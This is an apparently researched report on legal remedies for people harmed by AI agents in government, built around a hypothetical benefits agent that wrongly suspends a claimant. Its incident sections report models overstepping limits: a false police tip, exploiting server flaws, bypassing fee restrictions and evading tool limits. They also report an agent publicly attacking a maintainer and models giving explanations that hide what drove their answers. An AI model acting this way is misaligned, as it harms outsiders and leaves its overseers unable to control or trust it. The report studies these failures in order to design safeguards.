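The same file may also produce different results on different runs. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a small difference early on can send an agent to a different database. Britain's AI Security Institute saw large differences between runs when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK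 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

If the benefits agent would suspend the woman's payment in one run out of five, an agency that reruns her case four times has a 41% chance of seeing no suspension. Four reruns without a suspension would show that her payment depended partly on chance, but not that the original run malfunctioned. Nor would another suspension prove that the original decision was right. Landau and colleagues want agencies to be able to repeat a decision from the same inputs, which an ordinary agent does not guarantee.

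Variation also makes faults harder to trace. One wrong rule in Colorado's benefits software hurt everyone it applied to in the same way. Some of an agent's errors would be just as consistent, for instance if it were instructed to distrust different surnames. Others might appear in a handful of cases with nothing obvious in common.

### Several agents, several firms

The benefits agency might buy the agent from a software company that built it on another company's model. The agent might have a second agent search the database and a third write the letter. If the second agent confuses two men of the same name, the woman will not be able to tell from her letter where the mistake came from.

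Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that sometimes nobody is legally responsible for what an AI agent does. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can say it made a general-purpose tool.

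One proposed solution is to treat the agents' observable behaviour as evidence about the people behind them. A court would look at what goals an agent pursued, what consequences it could predict and what safety measures its makers had built in. It would then work out how each developer, operator and user had contributed, and divide the blame accordingly.

The gap they describe is narrower when a public agency runs the agent. A claimant who loses her benefit appeals against the agency, whichever company's software caused the mistake, and the agency cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a supplier. The problem returns if she seeks damages from the companies, as the Michigan plaintiffs did, or if the agency needs to find the fault and each supplier holds part of the record.

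It is wider when an agent acts against someone who has no dealings with its operator. The half-brother never applied for anything, so he has no claim to appeal about and may never receive a letter. Private individuals can cause similar trouble for one another. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in requests to governments that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. One concerns challenges to voter registrations in the United States, in which someone asks officials to remove another person from the electoral roll. The voter may then have to defend her registration against a stranger who prepared the challenge in a few minutes with a chatbot.

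In almost all of the 84 cases, people used a language model to write the text and did the rest themselves. The researchers had not yet seen clear signs of agents working through government websites on their own.

### What governments use agents for

The word "agent" covers systems with very different powers. Schmitz and colleagues apply it even to an ordinary chatbot that searches the web, so a government chatbot can count as an agent even if it cannot affect anyone's payments.

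Three British police forces use an agent called Bobbi to answer questions from the public. It resolved 82% of queries in its first week, according to a brief item in the news digest *Anthropic resolves Claude model glitches after removing evil AI stories*. That figure does not measure how many of the answers were right. Bobbi provides information and does not make decisions about the people who ask, but a wrong answer could still lead someone not to report a crime.

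In late 2025 the US Internal Revenue Service began to introduce AI agents from the software company Salesforce in several offices, including its Office of Appeals, where taxpayers contest what they owe. The agents help staff search and summarise material, and Salesforce said that people would still make the final decisions. But a summary that omits a taxpayer's best document could affect the result as much as a wrong recommendation would.

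Other projects were announced before they were built. In January 2026 the British government said it had chosen Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, its public website, starting with advice for people looking for work. The assistant would guide people through services rather than judge their claims. Suppliers' advertising is even weaker evidence. The digest that mentions Bobbi also reports that the software company UiPath lets government agencies run AI models on their own servers, but this shows only what agencies can buy.

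Unlike the benefits agent in the example, none of these systems, as described, suspends payments or accuses people of fraud on its own. But agencies have a reason to move toward such agents, because the public is already using AI to send them more work. Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Governments can respond by hiring staff or using AI to process the requests. They can also discourage requests with fees or limits, which is quicker but makes it harder for people to challenge a decision.

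### The false tip in Philadelphia

In the benefits example, the agent only takes actions that the agency has allowed. Agents have also done things to people that nobody planned.

In July 2026 Anthropic was running a test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model filled in the site's tip form with an invented message. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone matching the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reprints the message.

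Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms. The people who wrote the instructions had not anticipated a false report to homicide detectives. An agency that gives a benefits agent a list of forbidden actions also risks leaving out a harmful one.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. Until then the police did not know about it. They searched their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Officials did not explain why it had gone to spam, so it is unclear whether a more convincing message would have got through. If one had, detectives might have looked for a man who fitted the description, and he would have had no way of knowing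 that the witness did not exist.

The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they also reminded technology companies that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

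### Other unplanned actions

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a webpage-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. The company considered the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House.

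Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to "persistence", where a model that cannot complete its task works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The Philadelphia tip fits that description poorly, because the model faced no obstacle and was doing a task it had made up.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. An AI agent that handles benefits claims might likewise persist when it is locked out of a database and find another way in. The benefits agency would then have evidence about a claimant that it had no permission to collect, and the claimant's file might not show how the agent obtained it.

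Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. It said the tools had blocked every case it described, which is encouraging but does not show how they will handle new kinds of actions. Other developers have had similar trouble. Fortune reports that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September.

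An earlier case involved an agent run by a private individual. In February 2026 the agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the proposal because the project wanted a human behind such contributions. Shambaugh recounted on his blog that the agent then published a post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI.

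The person running the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and denied having told it to write the post. The denial is hard to check, so it is uncertain how much of the attack was the agent's own doing. Either way, Shambaugh had less recourse than a benefit claimant, because he had no agency to complain to and at first did not know who was responsible. Meanwhile, anyone who searched for his name could find the accusation.

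### How often this happens

A developer can count incidents and still have little idea how common they are. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A later search found a fourth incident in records the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

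These searches and the British test give very different rates:

| What investigators counted | What they searched | Simple rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three cases of unauthorised access | About 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| Four cases of unauthorised access | About 481 million records of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| Nine runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 runs of the British test | About 1 in 5 |

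Neither rate comes from a setting like a benefits office. The rate of 1 in 120 million looks reassuring mainly because the model had little or no chance to break into anything in most of those records. An automated filter found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them, and Claude then reviewed those. The rate of 1 in 5 comes from a test in which the model was asked to hack into a simulated network, with its usual safeguards against hacking turned off. Even for that test, the number is imprecise, because 9 out of 43 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%.

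No rate is available for behaviour like the false tip. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report did not give the number of incidents, the number of records reviewed or the share of runs affected. The company was still searching a much larger set of lower-risk records at the time. The tip does show that such behaviour can occur in an ordinary web task, without any instruction to attack something.

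It also went unnoticed until the developer searched its own records. The police had the message on file for almost three months and could not have told that an AI had written it. An agency that does not keep records of its agents' actions, or does not search them, would have no incidents to report, even if many had occurred.

None of these counts covers mistakes like the one in the benefits example, where the agent does only what it is allowed to do but reaches the wrong conclusion. An agent that never takes an unauthorised action could still wrongly suspend thousands of people. To measure how often this happens, an agency would need the kind of random check that could have exposed Michigan's false fraud findings, but with a much larger sample. If it checked 300 suspensions and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 1,000 people wrongly suspended out of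 100,000.

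## Which remedies carry over to AI agents

Most of the remedies were developed for systems that made one kind of decision by steps officials had fixed in advance. The benefits agent, however, chose its own steps. It treated an old caseworker's note and a car insurance record as evidence that a woman's half-brother was her partner, suspended her housing benefit and referred her to the fraud team. The remedies could still help her, but most need records or controls that the agency must set up before the agent starts work.

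### Notice before action

An agency can give notice before it acts only if it knows which of its actions will hurt someone. The harm is easy to foresee with a suspension but harder with an email to a landlord asking who lives in the flat, and an AI agent may take such a step without any official knowing.

The Australian Government's *Contestability*, part of its guidance on AI for federal agencies, says agencies should notify people of any administrative action that AI "materially influenced" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Administrative action includes using a power or performing a duty, as well as making a decision. An email that caused the woman to lose her home might qualify, but the agency would learn of the effect only afterwards.

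The agency would therefore have to sort the agent's possible actions in advance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a similar exercise in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which advises organisations to require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It gives sending messages and making payments as examples of irreversible ones. An agency could use the same list to decide which actions need advance notice, and hold back the suspension or the email until the woman has had time to reply.

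Such limits are more reliable when software enforces them. IMDA prefers blocking an agent's access to a tool over telling the agent not to use it. It also suggests refusing by default any new kind of action that has no approval policy. That default would probably have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

The agency should give notice before it acts on an inference, and state what the inference is. If the woman knows that the agency thinks the man is her partner, she can send two birth certificates. If the agency only asks her to prove that she lives alone, she won't know what she has to disprove. The agency need not give notice before it reads anything, since that would warn people who are committing fraud.

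### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Anyone could write out Robodebt's formula, but an agent built on a language model generates its explanation as text, which may not match what produced the result. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. Suppose the agent rejected the woman's reply because she and the man have different surnames, but its letter mentions only a missing tenancy agreement. She sends the agreement, and the agent rejects her again because the surnames still differ.

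*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out working notes before they answer, on 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The overall rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion. A caseworker's note could influence an AI benefits agent in a similar way.

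By a count of keywords, the working notes acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answers only 28.6%. An agency that copied the final answer into its letter would often leave out the factor the claimant most needed to know about. Counting keywords is crude, however. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model can mention a hint that had no effect on it, and argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An omission therefore does not prove that the rest of the explanation is false, but the woman still cannot correct the caseworker's note if nobody tells her that it counted against her.

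A larger experiment was more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to judge cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted how the first model would judge a similar case, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

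gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 78%, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so their explanations contained information about how they decided.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the next case wrong. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car hit the men and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

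Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied a case closer to the agent's rejection of the woman's reply. Small open models chose between possible answers to a quiz question, each with a short profile, and stated what a rejected answer lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the supposedly missing fact was in the text.

When a fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but in three other models the difference was not significant. An agency would probably buy much stronger models now, but the results suggest that an agent could reject evidence for lacking a document that the woman had enclosed, and that sending the document again might not help.

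Human officials also give reasons that differ from their real motives. Courts therefore check whether the stated reasons justify the decision, and they could treat an agent's reasons the same way. The agency would be held to the facts and rule it cited, and would lose if the facts were wrong or the rule didn't support the decision. This approach is weaker against discrimination, because the stated reasons may justify a decision that the agent actually based on the person's surname.

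### The action record as evidence

The right to see one's file assumes that the file contains the evidence behind the decision. An AI agent gathers evidence as it works, so the file may contain only its conclusion. A record of the agent's actions can fill this gap. The software around the model can log each step as it happens, so the record does not depend on the model's explanation of its own conduct. If the record shows that the agent received a certain entry from the insurance database, a tribunal can compare that entry with the database, but it has no similar way to check the agent's statement that it weighed all the evidence.

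A good record can also prove an omission, such as the agent's failure to check the electoral register. If the record lists the register among the sources the agent could have searched, but contains no search of it, the woman can show that the agency overlooked evidence within its reach. For this to work, the agency must keep:

- the agent's instructions, and the versions of the model and tools it used that day
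- the sources and tools available to it, including those it did not use
- each search and the exact data it returned
- each inference it saved, with a link to the data behind it
- each letter, payment change or other action, with the time and the name of anyone who approved it
- everyone to whom it sent the inference, such as the fraud team.

Landau and colleagues also propose that agencies keep their models' parameters, the numbers that training produces. An agency that rents a model cannot keep the parameters itself, so its contract should require the supplier to keep the old version available.

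The action record does not show how much weight the model gave each piece of evidence. A tribunal could test this by asking the agency to rerun the case many times with one fact changed. Suppose the agent suspends the woman's payment in 40 of 200 runs when the surnames differ, and in 10 of 200 when they match. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so the surnames affected the agent's decisions, even if the letter gave a different reason.

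The woman should be able to see her own record, except for private details about other people that are irrelevant to her case. Her half-brother should be able to see what the agency holds about him. A tribunal should see everything, including fraud indicators that the agency wants to keep secret. Auditors need records from many cases but rarely need the names.

IMDA recommends that organisations make it impossible to delete records of an agent's failures. But a permanent log of claimants' private lives is a risk in itself, and data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data. A reasonable compromise is to keep the record for as long as the agency can reclaim the money or rely on the accusation. An agency that deletes the record sooner should lose the right to do either.

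### Human review

A reviewer can correct an agent only if she can find out what it missed. An official who reads in the agent's summary that insurance data confirmed the person has a partner has no reason to doubt it. Even people who have the full evidence often follow bad advice, as the experiments with doctors and recruiters showed.

IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short, because people struggle with long logs. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since reviewers who respond fast and rarely overrule it may be approving everything. But a low overrule rate could equally mean that the agent is usually right. To tell the difference, an agency could mix in test cases with known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch.

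Proper review takes time. Suppose the agent proposes 2,000 suspensions a week. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes 667 hours, the work of about 18 full-time staff. Three people could do it at three minutes each, but nobody can read a claimant's letter, open the original records and look for missing evidence in that time.

An agency that wants real review has to pay for the 18. It should also have the reviewer read the woman's reply and the original records before seeing the agent's conclusion. The reviewer should be able to stop the fraud referral as well as the suspension. IMDA suggests that software refuse an action when no human supervisor is available. A staff shortage would then delay suspensions instead of letting them through unchecked.

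### Independent verification

American law requires federal agencies to verify a data match before they act on it. Verification adds little if it relies on the same source as the original suspicion, and AI agents make sources harder to tell apart.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls this problem "cascading hallucinations" in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agents. The term refers to false but plausible information that an agent generates and passes on to databases or other agents. An official who finds the word "partner" in the fraud team's file may take it as confirmation, when the fraud team got it from the benefits agent.

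A second agent would be a cheap way to check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose the first agent wrongly flags 100 people, and the second normally catches 80% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, 20 errors remain. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the second catches 40 of the other 50 errors but none of the shared ones, so 60 remain.

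Verification should therefore use a source that played no part in the suspicion, and look for evidence in the person's favour. In this case, birth records would show that the man and the woman share a parent. An agent could do this work well, because it can search many registers in minutes. But each search intrudes on someone's privacy, and the ICO warns organisations not to give agents access to data just because it might be useful later. The agency would need to decide in advance which sources are relevant to which question.

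### A burden of proof on the agency

There is a strong argument that an agency should have to prove the facts behind its AI agent's actions. The general argument for reversing the burden of proof is that whoever controls the records should lose if they are missing. That argument is stronger with an AI agent, because only the agency holds the record of what the agent did, and the claimant cannot know which evidence the agent chose in her case.

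The agency would have to prove that this man was her partner, not merely that its agent is usually right.

Cost is a weaker objection to requiring proof from AI agents than it was for older systems, because an agent can assemble the evidence while it works. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 suspensions a year, each stopping £500 a month, and that preparing and checking each file of proof costs £12. The files would cost £120,000, while the payments at stake would total £5 million a month.

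Payments to ineligible people are a more serious cost. If 8,000 of the suspensions are justified but the agency cannot prove 10% of them, it will keep paying 800 people £6,000 a year each, a total of £4.8 million a year. A graduated rule would reduce this loss. The agency could suspend a payment briefly, after notice, on reasonable suspicion. It would have to prove that its factual claims were more likely true than not before it ended the benefit or reclaimed money, and it would also have to prove intent before it alleged fraud.

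Some facts are known only to the claimant and her half-brother, such as whether they lived as a couple. If she could win by saying nothing, people with a real partner to hide would do best by ignoring the agency's letters. The approach in *Kerr*, which depends on who could have found out a fact, suggests that the agency should first prove what it can from its own records and reasonable searches, and then ask her a specific question. She would have to give an account, for instance that the man is her half-brother and stayed for three months, and the agency would then have to disprove it. If she did not answer, the agency could count her silence against her only if it could show that the question had reached her.

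Current guidance on AI does not go this far. The Australian guidance tells agencies to leave people's ordinary review rights intact, so a claimant who had to prove her case before would still have to. It also tells agencies to have someone who can answer questions in a court or tribunal about what an AI system did, but that person would be of little use without the action record.

### Correcting everyone affected by the same fault

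An agent's mistakes may be scattered, so one successful appeal may not expose the rest. Suppose a woman wins her appeal against the suspension of her benefits because the agent treated a shared address and different surnames as evidence of a couple. If the action records label each inference, the agency can search for other suspensions based on the same one. It might find 400 and recheck them all without waiting for appeals.

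It would also have to correct the copies held by the fraud team and other departments. The ICO gives the example of an agent that rates would-be tenants for a lettings company. If the agent draws on many datasets and makes its own inferences from them, the original error and its effects may be hard to find and correct.

Faults that leave no pattern to search for would still need random checks.

A model update can remove one fault and introduce another. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, documenting its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the agency applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. This requirement addresses the problem in the child benefit scheme, where HMRC dropped a safeguard after the pilot. But the threshold for requiring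 a new process would be hard to set, because suppliers often update their models and a slow process could keep a faulty version in use.

Caputo also proposes that courts defer to agencies that audit their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can serve many cases, so the resources needed for oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Deference makes sense when someone challenges the system as a whole, but much less when she disputes a fact about herself, because even an excellent audit cannot show whether she has a partner. Landau and colleagues want agencies to be able to abandon a system if it turns out that people cannot contest its results effectively.

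### Liability, and people the agency never dealt with

To get compensation, an injured person needs to find someone who is legally responsible. The ICO says an organisation cannot blame its AI agent, because agents are not legal entities and the organisation decides whether to use them. The obvious party to claim against is therefore the organisation.

A law could instead make AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. This would fit the false tip in Philadelphia, where the model did something its developer had not asked for. It would fit the benefits case poorly, because the agency wanted the agent to find undeclared partners and suspend their payments, and the agent did this to the wrong person. The claimant could use the law only if it counted a factual mistake as an unintended action.

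North Carolina shows a similar gap in American rules. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. The state's enacted and proposed enforcement provisions target offenders, creators and developers, but for harm from its own AI systems it has recommendations scheduled for 2026 and 2027. Federal proposals to override state AI laws focus on AI development and exempt state procurement, so the researchers expect each state to decide what residents can do about its own systems.

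The half-brother is in a weaker position than the claimant, because he has no decision to appeal. British data protection law gives him some help. The ICO explains that organisations must be transparent even with people they have no direct relationship with, and that an organisation that gets someone's data from another source must generally tell that person within a reasonable period. He could then ask for a copy of his data and have the false entry corrected, unless an exemption for investigating fraud applied. But correcting the entry would not compensate him for a job he lost because of it.

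*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a more radical scheme in which the people affected by an agent would vote on whether it keeps running. Supporters and opponents would contribute credits to opposing pots, and the agent would receive computing power only while support was far enough ahead. The operator would also put up a bond to cover harm.

Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. This is meant to stop a few rich contributors from deciding the result. If five supporters give 4 credits each, their side scores (5 × 2)², or 100, while a single opponent who gives 36 credits scores only 36.

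This is a theoretical model, meant for agents with a definable community and reversible effects. It fits the benefits agent poorly, because thousands of satisfied people would outvote the few hundred who were wrongly suspended. The half-brother would not know there was anything to vote on.

### When claimants have agents too

Caputo is hopeful about AI in government. Modern problems require expert agencies, but the more complex an agency's work becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to oversee it. AI could make oversight easier by explaining technical material plainly, exposing hidden assumptions and making large records easier to examine. Agencies could use it to process large numbers of claims, and outsiders could use it to check the results. In the benefits case, an agent might search the birth records before writing to anyone. If it didn't, the woman's adviser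 might use another agent to find that omission in a very long action record.

Almost every remedy works less well when claimants don't respond, and their own agents could also help them do so. Schmitz and colleagues describe how agents can explain rules, gather documents and track deadlines. The woman's assistant could notice that she has 14 days to reply, find the birth certificates and draft a letter.

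It could also make things worse. Google and the Singapore government tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. IMDA reports that in a significant number of cases the agent included personal details irrelevant to the application. An assistant that mentioned a visiting relative without being asked could prompt the kind of investigation this claimant faced.

More appeals also mean more work for agencies and courts. Schmitz and colleagues report that some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Claimants there now contest costly refusals more often because doing so has become easy, but there is no evidence that they are more likely to win. Of the 84 surges in the study, governments had introduced AI tools in 21 and made it harder to submit requests in 14, for example by limiting access. Such barriers deter poorer and less digitally skilled people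 most.

Suppose that each year the agency suspends 10,000 people, 1,000 of them appeal, and the tribunal can hear 1,500 cases. If AI assistants raise the number of appeals to 6,000, the backlog grows by 4,500 a year. Charging a fee to appeal would reduce the backlog, but it would deter people with good cases as well as bad ones. Checking the facts before each suspension would also reduce it, because fewer people would have a reason to appeal.

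The study cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and some surges began before ChatGPT appeared. A rise in appeals may also mean that people who always had a good case can finally bring it. Its findings are largely compatible with Caputo's view, but they show that the order in which an agency makes changes matters. An agency can introduce a fee quickly, but redesigning a service can take years. If it automates suspensions before it expands its capacity to hear appeals, it will be tempted to discourage them. Caputo notes that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, while the government was cutting its expert staff.

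### Rules that people can use

Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish rules that make AI systems visible to the government from rules that let affected people challenge those systems. They also distinguish duties an agency owes within government from rights a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but states that it creates no enforceable right, so a person who is not notified cannot use the framework to compel notice.

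Under this distinction, a law that only required agencies to keep action records would make the benefits agent visible without helping the claimant. She also needs a right to obtain her record and a tribunal that can examine it and issue an order that binds the agency.

IMDA's framework mainly concerns visibility and internal control. It advises organisations to give users a human contact in case they are unhappy with a decision, but the half-brother is not a user. British law gives people more rights to invoke through its safeguards for significant automated decisions. It is less settled how these safeguards apply to a long chain of small steps. The ICO describes its report on agents as "early thoughts". In May, the ICO (2026) listed dedicated guidance on agents among its plans for 2026/27.

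The table sets out what each remedy would need in order to work for someone in the claimant's position.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Does this hold for the agent? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before action | The agency knows which steps will cause harm | For suspensions, but not for many smaller steps | Software delays listed actions and blocks unlisted ones |
| Reasons | The stated reason produced the result | Not reliably | The agency commits to facts and a rule, and loses if they fail |
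| Access to the evidence | The file contains the evidence | Only if the system recorded each step | People can obtain a full action record |
| Human review | The reviewer can see what the agent missed | Not from a summary | Reviewers get the original records and enough time |
| Independent verification | The check uses a separate source | Not if agents share a model or copy each other | The agency checks sources that did not prompt the suspicion |
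| Burden of proof on the agency | The agency can find out the facts | Mostly, but not for private facts | The agency proves what it can find, and the person answers specific questions |
| Correction for everyone | Other cases show the same fault | Only for consistent faults | Searchable inferences, random checks and corrected copies |
| Liability | The injured person can find who is responsible | Usually for claimants, rarely for outsiders | Outsiders learn of the harm and can claim against the operator |
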